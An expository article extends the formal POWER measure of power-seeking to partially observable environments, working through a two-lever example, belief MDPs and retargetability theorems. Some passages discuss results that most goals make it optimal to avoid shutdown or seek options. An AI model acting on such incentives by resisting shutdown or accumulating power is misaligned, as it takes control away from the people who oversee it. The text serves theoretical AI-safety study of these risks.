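# Power-seeking measures in partially observable environments

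## What do the standard power measures assume an agent can see?

Power-seeking measures are mathematical quantities that express how much an agent could achieve or influence from a given position. They belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act. They grew out of an informal argument, made by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful for reaching them, such as resources or staying switched on. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, and Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that much of the worry about AI systems seizing power rests on it.

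The argument depends on the phrase "most goals", which has no clear meaning without a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides one. It also defines a quantity called POWER and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Other measures exist, notably empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. But POWER and its theorems are the usual reference point, and they describe an agent that always knows the exact state of its surroundings.

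### An environment in full view

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, each a complete description of the situation; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; and a reward function. In the version that Turner and colleagues use, the reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

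An agent in an MDP always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". Its behaviour can therefore take the form of a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The outcomes of its actions can still be uncertain. For example, a robot's wheels may slip when it tries to turn left.

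Future rewards usually count for less than present ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in fifteen steps is worth about 0.86 today. Discounting keeps the total finite when the agent acts forever. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that it can also be read as a chance of stopping, since the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

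The two-lever example is a toy environment small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in front of two doors. The first leads to a dead end, a room whose only exit leads to an outcome d. The second leads to a junction, a room with two levers. One lever leads to an outcome x and the other to an outcome y, and a bit fixed before the agent arrives determines which lever leads to which outcome. All three outcomes are permanent. The start and the two rooms have no reward. The rewards of d, x and y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

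Suppose first that a lamp on the wall displays the bit. The state then includes the bit, and an agent at the junction can choose to get either x or y.

### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's options by counting the futures it can bring about. Counting actions would not work, because ten buttons may all open the same door. They record each future as a visit distribution, which lists the discounted expected time that a policy spends in each state.

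If γ = 0.9 and the agent's policy is to go to the junction and pull the lever for x, its visit to the start at step zero contributes 1, and its visit to the junction at step one contributes 0.9. The agent is at x from step two onwards, which contributes 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The entries add up to 10 because the total for any policy is 1/(1 − γ).

The value of a policy is then a simple product. Multiply each entry of the visit distribution by the reward of that state and add up the results:

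value = f · r

where f is the visit distribution and r is the reward function written as a list of numbers. If d is worth 0.6, x 0.2 and y 0.9, the three sensible policies have values of 8.1 times those figures: 4.86 for d, 1.62 for x and 7.29 for y. The environment determines which lists f are available, the goal determines r, and the two meet only in the product. This separation lets Turner and colleagues hold an environment fixed and ask what happens as the goal varies.

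The theorems can ignore dominated visit distributions, which no goal makes strictly better than all the alternatives. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them forever, but no goal makes alternating strictly better than settling in whichever state has the higher reward.

### The POWER formula

One strand of philosophical writing treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn that into a number. Write V_R(s) for the optimal value at state s under the reward function R, that is, the highest value that any policy attains from there. Then:

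POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of ( V_R(s) − R(s) )

To compute the average, the analyst has to choose a probability distribution over reward functions. The standard neutral choice is to draw rewards independently from a uniform distribution.

V_R(s) is the value of the best policy for R, so the measure takes a maximum for each R before averaging. This means the agent learns its goal first and then picks a policy to suit it. If it had to pick one policy before its goal was drawn, the dead end and the junction would both score exactly 1/2, and the second lever would add no value.

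Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state. The agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so the reward should not count as control over the future.

The factor in front is a normalisation. The discounted visits after the present step add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the inverse turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1/9. An agent at the junction that chooses y = 0.9 spends one unit of discounted time at the junction and nine at y, for a value of 8.1. Multiplying this by 1/9 gives 0.9 again.

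So for a single goal, the normalised value of the dead end is the reward of d, and that of the junction is the larger of x and y. One uniform draw averages 1/2. Two independent draws both fall below a number m with probability m squared, so the larger draw averages 2/3. The dead end therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction 2/3, whatever the discount factor and whichever value the lamp displays. A third lever with its own outcome would raise the junction's POWER to 3/4, because the expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1).

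In some states, POWER depends on the discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues also calculate it for a state where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbour, but cannot stay at the neighbour for two steps in a row. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. It falls because an impatient agent cares only about the next step, when it can be in either state, while a patient agent also cares about later steps and can be at the neighbour only every other step.

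### More POWER and more often optimal are different things

POWER is an average payoff. A separate quantity is the probability that an action is optimal, meaning that some optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward function takes that action. In the two-lever example, entering the junction is optimal unless d has the highest reward of the three. The three rewards are independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest, so entering the junction is optimal with probability two thirds.

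The junction's POWER and the share of goals for which the junction is optimal are both 2/3, but this is a coincidence of uniform rewards. If every reward is squared, which makes high rewards rarer, the junction's POWER falls to 1/2 and the dead end's falls to 1/3. The share of goals for which the junction is optimal stays at 2/3, because squaring does not change which outcome ranks first.

An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only one third of goals, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds. The state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. The claim that optimal agents seek power is therefore not a tautology under these definitions, and proving it requires conditions.

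### What "most goals" means

Both quantities depend on the distribution over reward functions. For example, a distribution that puts all reward on the dead end's outcome gives the dead end maximal POWER. A theorem about what goals tend to favour would be of little use if choosing another distribution could reverse its conclusion.

Comparing a goal with its permuted variants avoids this problem. These variants are all the goals that result from assigning the same utilities to different outcomes. For example, the utilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 can be assigned to d, x and y in six ways. In two of them, d gets 0.9 and the dead end is optimal. In the other four, x or y gets 0.9 and the junction is optimal. Any goal that gives the three outcomes three different utilities has the same four-to-two split. The general theory uses permutations of all states, which can also be applied to a whole distribution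 over reward functions. A statement then holds for most goals if, for every goal, it is strictly true for at least as many variants as its reverse is.

The main 2021 result for a choice between two actions assumes that the options available after one action contain a copy of the options available after the other, meaning that exchanging some pairs of states turns the smaller set of visit distributions into part of the larger. It also assumes that the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action or one with identical effects. Then, for every goal and at every discount factor, at least half of the goal's permuted variants make the action with the larger set at least as likely to be optimal as the other. A similar result for POWER requires that the smaller side offer no way back to the point of choice. If the larger set also contains a useful option outside the copy,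 the claim does not hold with the two actions swapped.

The two-lever example illustrates the idea of the proof. The dead end leads only to d, while the junction leads to x or y. Exchanging the dead end with the junction and d with x therefore turns the dead end's one option into one of the junction's two. If the dead end is strictly better for a variant, that variant's highest utility must be on d. Swapping the utilities of d and x puts the highest utility on x, so the junction becomes strictly better. This swap pairs different variants with different partners, so the variants that favor the dead end can never outnumber those that favor the junction. The same argument works with y in place of x, which is why the split is two to one rather than even.

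"At least half" is a modest guarantee, and it covers only one pair of actions at a time. Even if most variants rank shutdown below a small room, and most rank the small room below a large one, these may not be the same variants, so most need not share the full ranking. Exact copies are also hard to find outside simple examples. Turner and colleagues prove results with easier conditions for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because the only places that matter to such an agent are those where it can end up for good. One consequence is that these agents tend to avoid any particular state that has no exit. In Pac-Man, if being killed by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state while surviving keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, even though the great majority look nothing like the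 game's score.

Thorstad doubts that these results predict what an actual system will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, but the agent pursues its original goal, not the permuted one. Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large, fully connected and inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the theorem, most variants of the agent's goal now favour entering Dreamland. Either that is right, and engineers have an easy way to contain a dangerous agent, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

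These objections apply to the step from a count of variants to a forecast, not to the mathematics. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They weight all variants equally, but note that some may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They proved a fact about the structure of fully observed environments. We can investigate whether it still holds when the agent sees less without settling how often real goals resemble random permutations.

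### Where the assumption of sight enters

The POWER formula has no term for observation, but its use of policies assumes that the agent can tell every state apart. A policy assigns an action to each state, so the maximum inside V_R(s) includes policies that act differently in two states even if those states would look identical to the agent. In the two-lever example, the best policy for a goal that gives x a high reward is to pull one lever when the bit is 0 and the other when it is 1. The junction's POWER of 2/3 depends on policies of this kind.

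Turner and colleagues raise a related problem. Under some policy, the reader of their paper would buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore propose a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an environment with so many actions that an agent exploring at random would almost never discover the two that lead somewhere special.

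That agent does not know how its environment works. An agent can also know the rules perfectly and be unsure which state it is in. These two kinds of uncertainty can overlap. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats an environment with a fixed but unknown parameter as a case of hidden state. The bit in the two-lever example is such a parameter, so we can describe an agent that cannot see it as ignorant of either the state or what the levers do.

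### Observations and beliefs

The standard model for an agent with limited sight is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action just taken and the resulting state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

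Observations can fail to reveal the state because they are noisy, or because different states look the same. A robot that sees a door in front of it may be in any of a dozen corridors, each of which requires a different turn. If it chose actions from its latest observation alone, it would turn the same way at every identical door, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". The robot therefore has to remember past actions and observations, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions and two possible observations, there are more than a million histories of length ten. Planning researchers call this growth the curse of history (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, 2026).

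A belief compresses the history. It is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and the agent revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

new belief in s′ = (probability of the observation in s′) × (probability, under the old belief, that the action led to s′) ÷ (overall probability of the observation)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each ordinary square. After it tries to move east, but before it looks, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square,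 and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is fairly confident that it is in the easternmost square, even though it has only seen squares that look identical.

A correctly computed belief contains everything from the past that helps the agent predict the state or choose an action. A POMDP therefore has an equivalent, called the belief MDP, in which each state is a belief. An optimal policy for the belief MDP yields optimal behaviour in the original problem. The agent always knows its "state" in the belief MDP, because it knows what it believes. However, even two hidden states produce a continuum of beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. Defining POWER from a belief also requires care, because the maximum must cover only policies that the agent can carry out with its observations.

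In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues warn that agents in the real world often see only part of their situation and that training seldom produces an optimal policy. They list partially observable environments among the problems for future work. They expected their key conclusions to generalise but did not prove this. Turner and Tadepalli, who later extended the theory to many kinds of decision-making besides optimal choice, also begin by acknowledging that the real world is not fully observable.

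More recent work supports this caution. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts two ways of training language models. It treats older preference training, in which the model gives one reply to one prompt, as a degenerate MDP with a single step and nothing hidden. For models that act over many steps, calling tools and browsing websites, it uses a POMDP. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) likewise models a language-model agent as acting on the history of its observations rather than on the underlying state.

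Suppose the lamp in the two-lever example is off. The levers work as before and still lead to x and y. If a fair coin set the bit, the agent at the junction assigns probability one half to each of two states that look the same, so it cannot tell which lever leads to which outcome. Does hiding the state strengthen or weaken the agent's incentive to go to the junction?

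## How is power defined for an agent that has only a belief?

POWER takes a known state as its input, so it is undefined for an agent at the junction with the lamp off unless we extend the definition. Three extensions seem natural, but they give different results even with only two levers. To see why, we can build the belief MDP for the example and try to measure power in it.

### Building the belief MDP

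The construction of the belief MDP repeats one calculation for every belief and action. The belief's probabilities for the current hidden state determine the probability of each state the action could lead to, and these determine the probability of each observation the agent could receive. Bayes' rule turns each observation into a new belief, and the action leads to that belief with the observation's probability. If several observations produce the same belief, their probabilities add up, as Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi explain in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019). The reward of a belief is the average reward of the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities.

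Suppose the lamp in the two-lever example is faulty. It shows the true bit with probability q, which is between 1/2 and 1, and the wrong bit otherwise. The left lever leads to x if the bit is 0 and to y if it is 1, and the right lever does the opposite. The agent always knows which room it is in, so its belief can be described by one number, p, the probability that the left lever leads to x. A fair coin flip set the bit, so p starts at 1/2.

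Let q be 0.75. The agent is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 when it enters the junction. If it sees a 0, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. If it sees a 1, p falls to 0.25. In the belief MDP, entering the junction therefore leads to p = 0.75 half the time and to p = 0.25 the other half. The dead end has no lamp, so entering it leaves p at 0.5.

The belief also determines what each lever is worth. Under the earlier goal, d is worth 0.6, x 0.2 and y 0.9, with all values here on the normalised scale. At p = 0.75, the left lever is worth 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375, and the right lever is worth 0.725. The agent pulls the right lever, which is worth more than the dead end. Without the lamp, both levers are worth 0.55, so the dead end is the better choice.

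All the randomness in a belief MDP comes from the observations, as Wei points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024). The agent's current belief, action and observation together determine its next belief. If the agent never observes anything, its belief therefore changes deterministically. For example, if it pulls a lever without learning the outcome, it assigns equal probability to x and y, whichever lever it chose.

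Translating a partially observable problem into a belief MDP preserves its optimal value. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose first move earns 1 and takes it to one of two identical-looking states with equal probability. In one state, action a earns another 1 and action b earns nothing. In the other, a earns nothing and b earns 2. The agent does best by choosing b, for an expected total of 2, which is also the optimal value of the belief MDP. If the agent could tell the two states apart, its expected total would be 5/2.

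### Averaging over the hidden states

The cheapest way to score a belief is to look up the POWER of each possible state and take the average:

average state POWER(b) = sum over states s of b(s) × POWER(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the belief gives to s. Both of the junction's states have a POWER of 2/3, so the average is 2/3 whether the lamp works, misleads the agent a quarter of the time or is off. That cannot be right for an agent in the dark. The maximum inside POWER(s) assumes an agent that can see the bit, and averaging afterwards does not change that.

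Belief POWER puts the average inside the maximum. For each goal, find the policy that does best on average across the hidden states, using only what the agent can observe. Then average the results over goals:

belief POWER(b) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [ the maximum, over observation-based policies π, of the sum over s of b(s) × ( V_R^π(s) − R(s) ) ]

Here V_R^π(s) is the value of policy π for goal R when the hidden state is s. A policy is observation-based if it makes the same choice after any two histories that look the same to the agent. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) describes POMDPs as MDPs whose policies must be observation-based. If the agent sees every state, this restriction has no effect and belief POWER is the same as POWER.

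At the junction, the best an agent can do is to trust the lamp and pull the lever that probably leads to the outcome it prefers. It gets the larger of x and y with probability q and the smaller with probability 1 − q. For uniform rewards, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so

belief POWER of the junction = q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3

Belief POWER at the junction is 1/2 when the lamp is right half the time, 7/12 when it is right with probability q = 0.75, and 2/3 when it is always right. At the dead end it is 1/2 for every q, because the single exit does not depend on the bit. An agent whose lamp is right only half the time therefore has no more belief POWER at the junction than at the dead end, since the second lever adds nothing if the agent cannot tell it from the first.

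### A separate reward for every belief

A third approach is to apply the original formula directly to the belief MDP, since it is also an MDP, and draw an independent reward for each belief. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for MDPs with finitely many states, and a belief MDP usually has infinitely many. But an agent in the two-lever example can reach only a handful of beliefs, so the calculation is possible there.

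Oddly, an agent whose lamp is barely better than a coin toss can have as much POWER under this definition as one with perfect sight. Suppose the lamp is right 51% of the time and the agent never finds out which outcome it got. After the agent sees a 0, the left lever leads to a belief of 51% x and 49% y, and the right lever leads to 49% x and 51% y. In the belief MDP, these are two different states with independent rewards. The agent takes the larger reward, which averages 2/3, the same as with perfect sight.

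| Accuracy of the lamp (q) | Average state POWER | Belief POWER | Separate reward for each belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.667 | 0.503 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The problem gets worse with a third lever that pulls one of the other two at random. No goal about x, y and d makes this lever strictly better than both of the others. But when q is 0.75, pulling it leads to a new belief, an even split, which has its own reward. This raises the score to 3/4, higher than an agent that sees the full state can achieve at the same junction for goals about outcomes.

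These numbers measure something else because they are based on goals about the agent's own beliefs. A goal about hidden states leaves much less freedom in assigning rewards to beliefs. If x is worth 0.2 and y is worth 0.9, a belief that gives x a 51% chance and y a 49% chance must be worth 0.543, and one with those chances swapped must be worth 0.557. The reward is linear in the belief, so the rewards of the certain outcomes determine all the others. Rewards drawn independently for each belief are almost never linear.

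Goals about beliefs can be useful. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model for them because some tasks, such as finding out which state the world is in, have no equivalent reward on states. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives the example of a reward equal to the distance between the belief and an even split. With two states, this reward is 1 when the agent is certain of either state and 0 at an even split. A reward linear in the belief would have to be 1 at the even split too, because the even split is the average of the two certain beliefs. Reversing the sign produces an agent that prefers not to know. A power measure dominated by such preferences does not show how much an agent can do to the world.

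### The state average is an upper limit

For goals about hidden states, belief POWER is at most the average POWER of the possible states, weighted by the belief. For any given goal, an observation-based policy earns at most as much in each hidden state as the best policy for that state. Weighting the states by the belief preserves this inequality, so even the best observation-based policy has an average value no higher than the average of the states' optimal values. Both measures subtract the same expected current reward and use the same normalisation, so the inequality still holds after averaging over goals.

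The two sides are equal for a given goal if a single observation-based policy is optimal in every state the agent might be in. This can happen even when the agent observes little of its environment. Konsta and colleagues consider a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts on a random square and has to reach the bottom right corner. If the agent can see every square, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can match this with sensors on only the other two squares of the right-hand column, because it can go right until a sensor detects it and then go down. Placing the sensors on two badly chosen squares raises the average to 2.75.

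Belief POWER averages over many goals, though, and sensors that suit one goal may not suit another. If the target were the top left corner, the agent would need to move left from the square beside the corner and up from the square below it, but it could not tell these two squares apart.

Some planning algorithms also make the error of averaging over states, and planning researchers have long known about it. Solving a POMDP exactly often takes too much computation, so these algorithms solve the fully observed problem instead. They rate each action by the reward a fully informed agent would go on to collect, averaged over the hidden states. One of them, QMDP, in effect treats all uncertainty as disappearing after the next step. With the lamp off and the same goal as before, QMDP rates the junction at 0.9, the full reward of y. The agent goes there, has to guess, and gets 0.55 on average, less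 than the 0.6 it would have got from the dead end.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) uses a standard puzzle to show how large the gap can be between the average of the known-state values and what an agent with only a belief earns. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of 0, opening the other gives 100, and listening gives −1 and reveals where the tiger is. An agent that knew the tiger's location would earn 100 in either state, so the average of the known-state values is 100. An agent that doesn't know the location earns 50 on average if it opens a door straight away and 99 if it listens first.

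Arora and colleagues conclude that planners of this kind will never listen, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would have no reason to. This seems too strong for their own example. A planner that assumes the agent will know everything after one step should rate listening at 99 and either door at 50, so the agent would listen. The planner would fail if the agent could also wait without penalty. It would rate waiting at 100, because it assumes the knowledge will arrive anyway, and the agent would wait forever.

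Wei studies the opposite mistake, in which a planner ignores that later observations will change its beliefs. Before an agent with a lamp of accuracy 0.75 enters the junction, such a planner would estimate the junction's average value at 1/2. A planner that expected to have full knowledge would estimate it at 2/3. The correct value is 7/12.

### Better sensors cannot hurt, if they are free

Belief POWER also never falls when the agent gets finer observations at no cost. Suppose one agent has a lamp that is right 90% of the time and another has one that is right 75% of the time. If the first agent flips each reading with probability 3/16, its readings are also right 75% of the time, so it can copy any policy of the second. The first agent's best policy is therefore at least as good as the second's for every goal, and so also on average over goals.

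The same argument works whenever adding noise to the finer observations could reproduce the coarser ones, a relation known as Blackwell's order. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (Krishnamurthy, 2018) states the result for problems in which actions select a sensor but do not change the state. Andriotis and colleagues prove a version for the maintenance of ageing structures, where repairs do change the state. The best policy with only default observations does no better than the best policy with inspections, which does no better than the best policy with full sight. In one of their examples, a system of three deteriorating components, perfect information saved about a quarter of the cost of the best blind policy.

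Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. Krishnamurthy describes one sensor that is more accurate in the middle of a range of states and another that is more accurate at the two ends. Adding noise to either sensor's readings does not reproduce the other's, so which sensor gives an agent more belief POWER can depend on the environment and the distribution of goals. This problem does not arise for the faulty lamp because it is equally reliable for both values of the bit, and Krishnamurthy notes that accuracy alone ranks such sensors.

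The comparison assumes that the sensor is free and that installing it changes neither how the environment behaves nor what the agent's actions can do. It also applies to the best policy, not to any fixed rule. Andriotis and colleagues tested a simple rule for the three components, which was to repair a component if the latest observation showed the worst condition and otherwise do nothing. The lifetime cost was 665.09 when observations were right 96% of the time and 665.94 when they were perfect, a small increase but larger than the margin of error. Because the rule used only the latest observation, it could not make proper use of better information.

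### Belief POWER is convex

The last of the three facts is about how value changes with the belief. A plan specifies what to do after each possible run of observations. For a fixed goal, a plan's value is linear in the belief, because it is a weighted average of what the plan earns in each hidden state. If x is worth 0.2 and y is worth 0.9, pulling the left lever is worth 0.9 − 0.7p and pulling the right lever is worth 0.2 + 0.7p. The agent chooses whichever is higher, so its value is 0.55 at p = 1/2 and rises to 0.9 at p = 0 and p = 1.

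The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that its value at a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. Averaging over goals preserves convexity, as does subtracting the expected current reward, which is a straight line, so belief POWER is also convex. For the junction it equals 1/2 + |2p − 1|/6, which forms a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of the value function to help train neural networks that solve belief MDPs.

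Convexity implies that an observation cannot lower belief POWER on average, although a particular reading can. Suppose the coin was biased, so that p is 0.9 before the agent looks at a lamp with an accuracy of 0.75. The junction's belief POWER is 0.633. A reading of 0, which has probability 0.7, raises p to 0.964 and belief POWER to 0.655. A reading of 1, which has probability 0.3, lowers p to 0.75 and belief POWER to 0.583. The average stays at 0.633. The lamp has no value to this agent because neither reading would change which lever it pulls.

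Free information can harm an agent whose goal concerns its own beliefs. Araya and colleagues show that the value function remains convex if the reward is convex in the belief, but Molloy notes that most rewards for staying uncertain are not convex. For example, an agent that prefers not to know might have a reward equal to minus the distance between its belief and an even split. In the dark, its reward is 0 per step. A lamp with an accuracy of 0.75 lowers this to −0.5 if the agent cannot avoid seeing it.

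### What the derivations take for granted

Like the original POWER, all three results assume that the agent knows its goal before it chooses a policy. They also assume that the agent has a correct model of its environment and forgets nothing. If the lamp were in the corridor and the agent forgot the reading on the way to the junction, it would be back at 1/2.

Konsta and colleagues give a case in which memory makes a large difference. An agent on a line of five positions starts one or two steps from the middle and has to reach it. The agent can see how far away the middle is but not in which direction, and each move fails half the time. With memory, it can try one direction, notice whether the distance changes and correct itself, which takes about 4.7 steps on average. Without memory, the best it can do is choose directions at random, which takes 10. A fixed rule with no memory never reaches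 the middle from some starting positions.

A less obvious assumption is that rewards reveal nothing about the hidden state. The standard belief update uses the agent's actions and observations but not the rewards it has received. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) argue that this wastes evidence, because rewards can help identify the hidden state. They found that including rewards could make planning faster and improve its solutions.

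Rewards that leak information about the state would complicate belief POWER, because what the agent observes would then depend on its goal. In the two-lever example the outcomes are permanent, so the reward arrives too late to be useful. If agents could try again, one that values x at 0.2 and y at 0.9 would know the bit after one pull, while one that values them equally would learn nothing from its reward. The two agents would no longer have the same set of policies to choose from, although average state POWER would still be an upper limit for both.

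### Comparing sensors is not comparing positions

Each of these results applies to a change in what the agent knows at a fixed position. A better lamp cannot lower the junction's belief POWER, but the junction may still have more or less belief POWER than another position. The upper limit does not determine which has more either, because uncertainty can reduce belief POWER far more at one position than at another.

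If one room has three unlabelled levers, each leading to a different outcome, and another has two labelled ones, the average state POWER is 3/4 in the first room and 2/3 in the second. But an agent in the first room has to guess, so its belief POWER there is only 1/2, which is lower than the 2/3 it still has in the second room.

Even a correct ranking by belief POWER would not determine what the agent does. Turner and colleagues found a fully observed environment in which the action leading to more POWER is optimal for fewer goals. Belief POWER and POWER are the same there, so the counterexample still applies. Finding out what most goals favour requires comparing the permuted variants of each goal, as the theorems do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows more generally that no notion of power that could be a convergent instrumental goal completely ranks the options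 an agent might face. When such a notion leaves two options unranked, knowing that the agent seeks power does not help predict which one it will take.

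## Do the power-seeking theorems still hold when the state is hidden?

The power-seeking theorems do not require an agent to see its state, but hiding the state often removes the symmetry they depend on. The theorems compare the futures available on each side of a choice, and they apply only if the larger set of futures contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. An agent that sees only part of its state often has to choose among gambles, and no relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble. With the lamp off in the two-lever example, whether most variants of a goal prefer the dead end or the junction depends on the goal.

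### Lotteries instead of states

The 2021 proofs concern MDPs, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the core argument needs only a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and a set of lotteries to choose from. Each lottery is the probability distribution over outcomes that some policy would produce. If we list the outcomes in the order d, x, y, then d for certain is (1, 0, 0) and an even chance of x or y is (0, 1/2, 1/2). A lottery's expected utility is its dot product with the utilities, just as a visit distribution's value is its dot product with the rewards. A visit distribution becomes a lottery over states if we rescale its entries to add up to 1.

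An outcome can be a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using goals about what appears on the screen.

The agent doesn't have to choose the best lottery either. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning that permuting its goal can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In the simplest sense, a procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if one fixed permutation turns every goal that makes it more likely to choose from A into a goal that makes it more likely to choose from B. By the same pairing argument as in the 2021 proof, at least as many variants of a goal then favour B as favour A.

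A stronger version uses n permutations. Each must reverse the choice and produce an allowed goal, and no two may lead to the same variant. Then at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A. With the lamp on, swapping d with x and swapping d with y meet these conditions, which gives the junction its two-to-one majority.

Turner and Tadepalli show that this works for a wide range of agents. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also tends to enter the junction, since the worst outcome is more often x or y than d. A satisficer, which picks at random among the options that meet some threshold, has a weaker tendency to do so. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0 and a threshold of 3, it always enters the junction in the two variants where d is worth 0, and is equally likely to enter the junction or go to the dead end in the other four. An agent that goes to the dead end whatever its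 goal is not retargetable.

### The conditions of Theorem A.13

Theorem A.13, in the appendix to the same paper, is the most useful version for hidden states. Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from, and let A and B be the two parts being compared. The theorem has three conditions.

1. B contains n copies of A. This means that there are n permutations of the outcomes, each made up only of swaps between pairs, and each turns A into a part of B. Each permutation must also leave the copies made by the others unchanged.
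2. Each of these permutations turns C into itself.
3. The probability of choosing from A or B depends on the goal only through the expected utilities of the available lotteries.

If all three conditions hold, then for every goal, at least n times as many variants make B more likely to be chosen than A as make A more likely to be chosen than B. Variants that make A and B equally likely count toward neither total.

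The second condition ensures that a swap changes which lottery is attractive without changing the alternatives it is compared with. The third condition covers agents that choose the best lottery, agents that choose the worst, and agents that choose at random but are more likely to pick better lotteries. It excludes an agent that dislikes a particular action for its own sake, unless that dislike is part of the outcomes.

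The theorem also proves a 2021 conjecture by Turner and colleagues that if one side has 500 times as many options, it should be better for at least 500 times as many variants. Turner and Tadepalli take "500 times as many options" to mean that the larger side contains 500 copies of the smaller.

### Why a finite POMDP fits

None of the conditions involves what the agent can see. A POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations that ends after a fixed number of steps has finitely many deterministic policies, because each policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two actions, two observations and three decisions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations in which the agent has to act, and so 2^7 = 128 policies. With ten decisions, there are 1,023 situations and 2^1023 policies, which is far too many to list.

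The agent's initial belief and the transition and observation probabilities determine how likely each outcome is under each policy. Each policy therefore produces one lottery over outcomes, and a finite set of policies produces a finite set of lotteries. Randomising doesn't help an agent that wants the best lottery, because a mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in it.

In the two-lever example with a faulty lamp, an agent that enters the junction can follow one of four rules: always pull the left lever, always pull the right one, trust the lamp to get x, or trust it to get y. If the lamp is right with probability q, trusting it to get x produces x with probability q and y otherwise. Trusting it to get y reverses these probabilities, and ignoring the lamp gives an even chance of each. With the dead end, this makes four distinct lotteries for any q between 1/2 and 1. When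 the lamp is no better than a coin toss, all four rules give the same even chance, so the only distinct lotteries are that one and the dead end.

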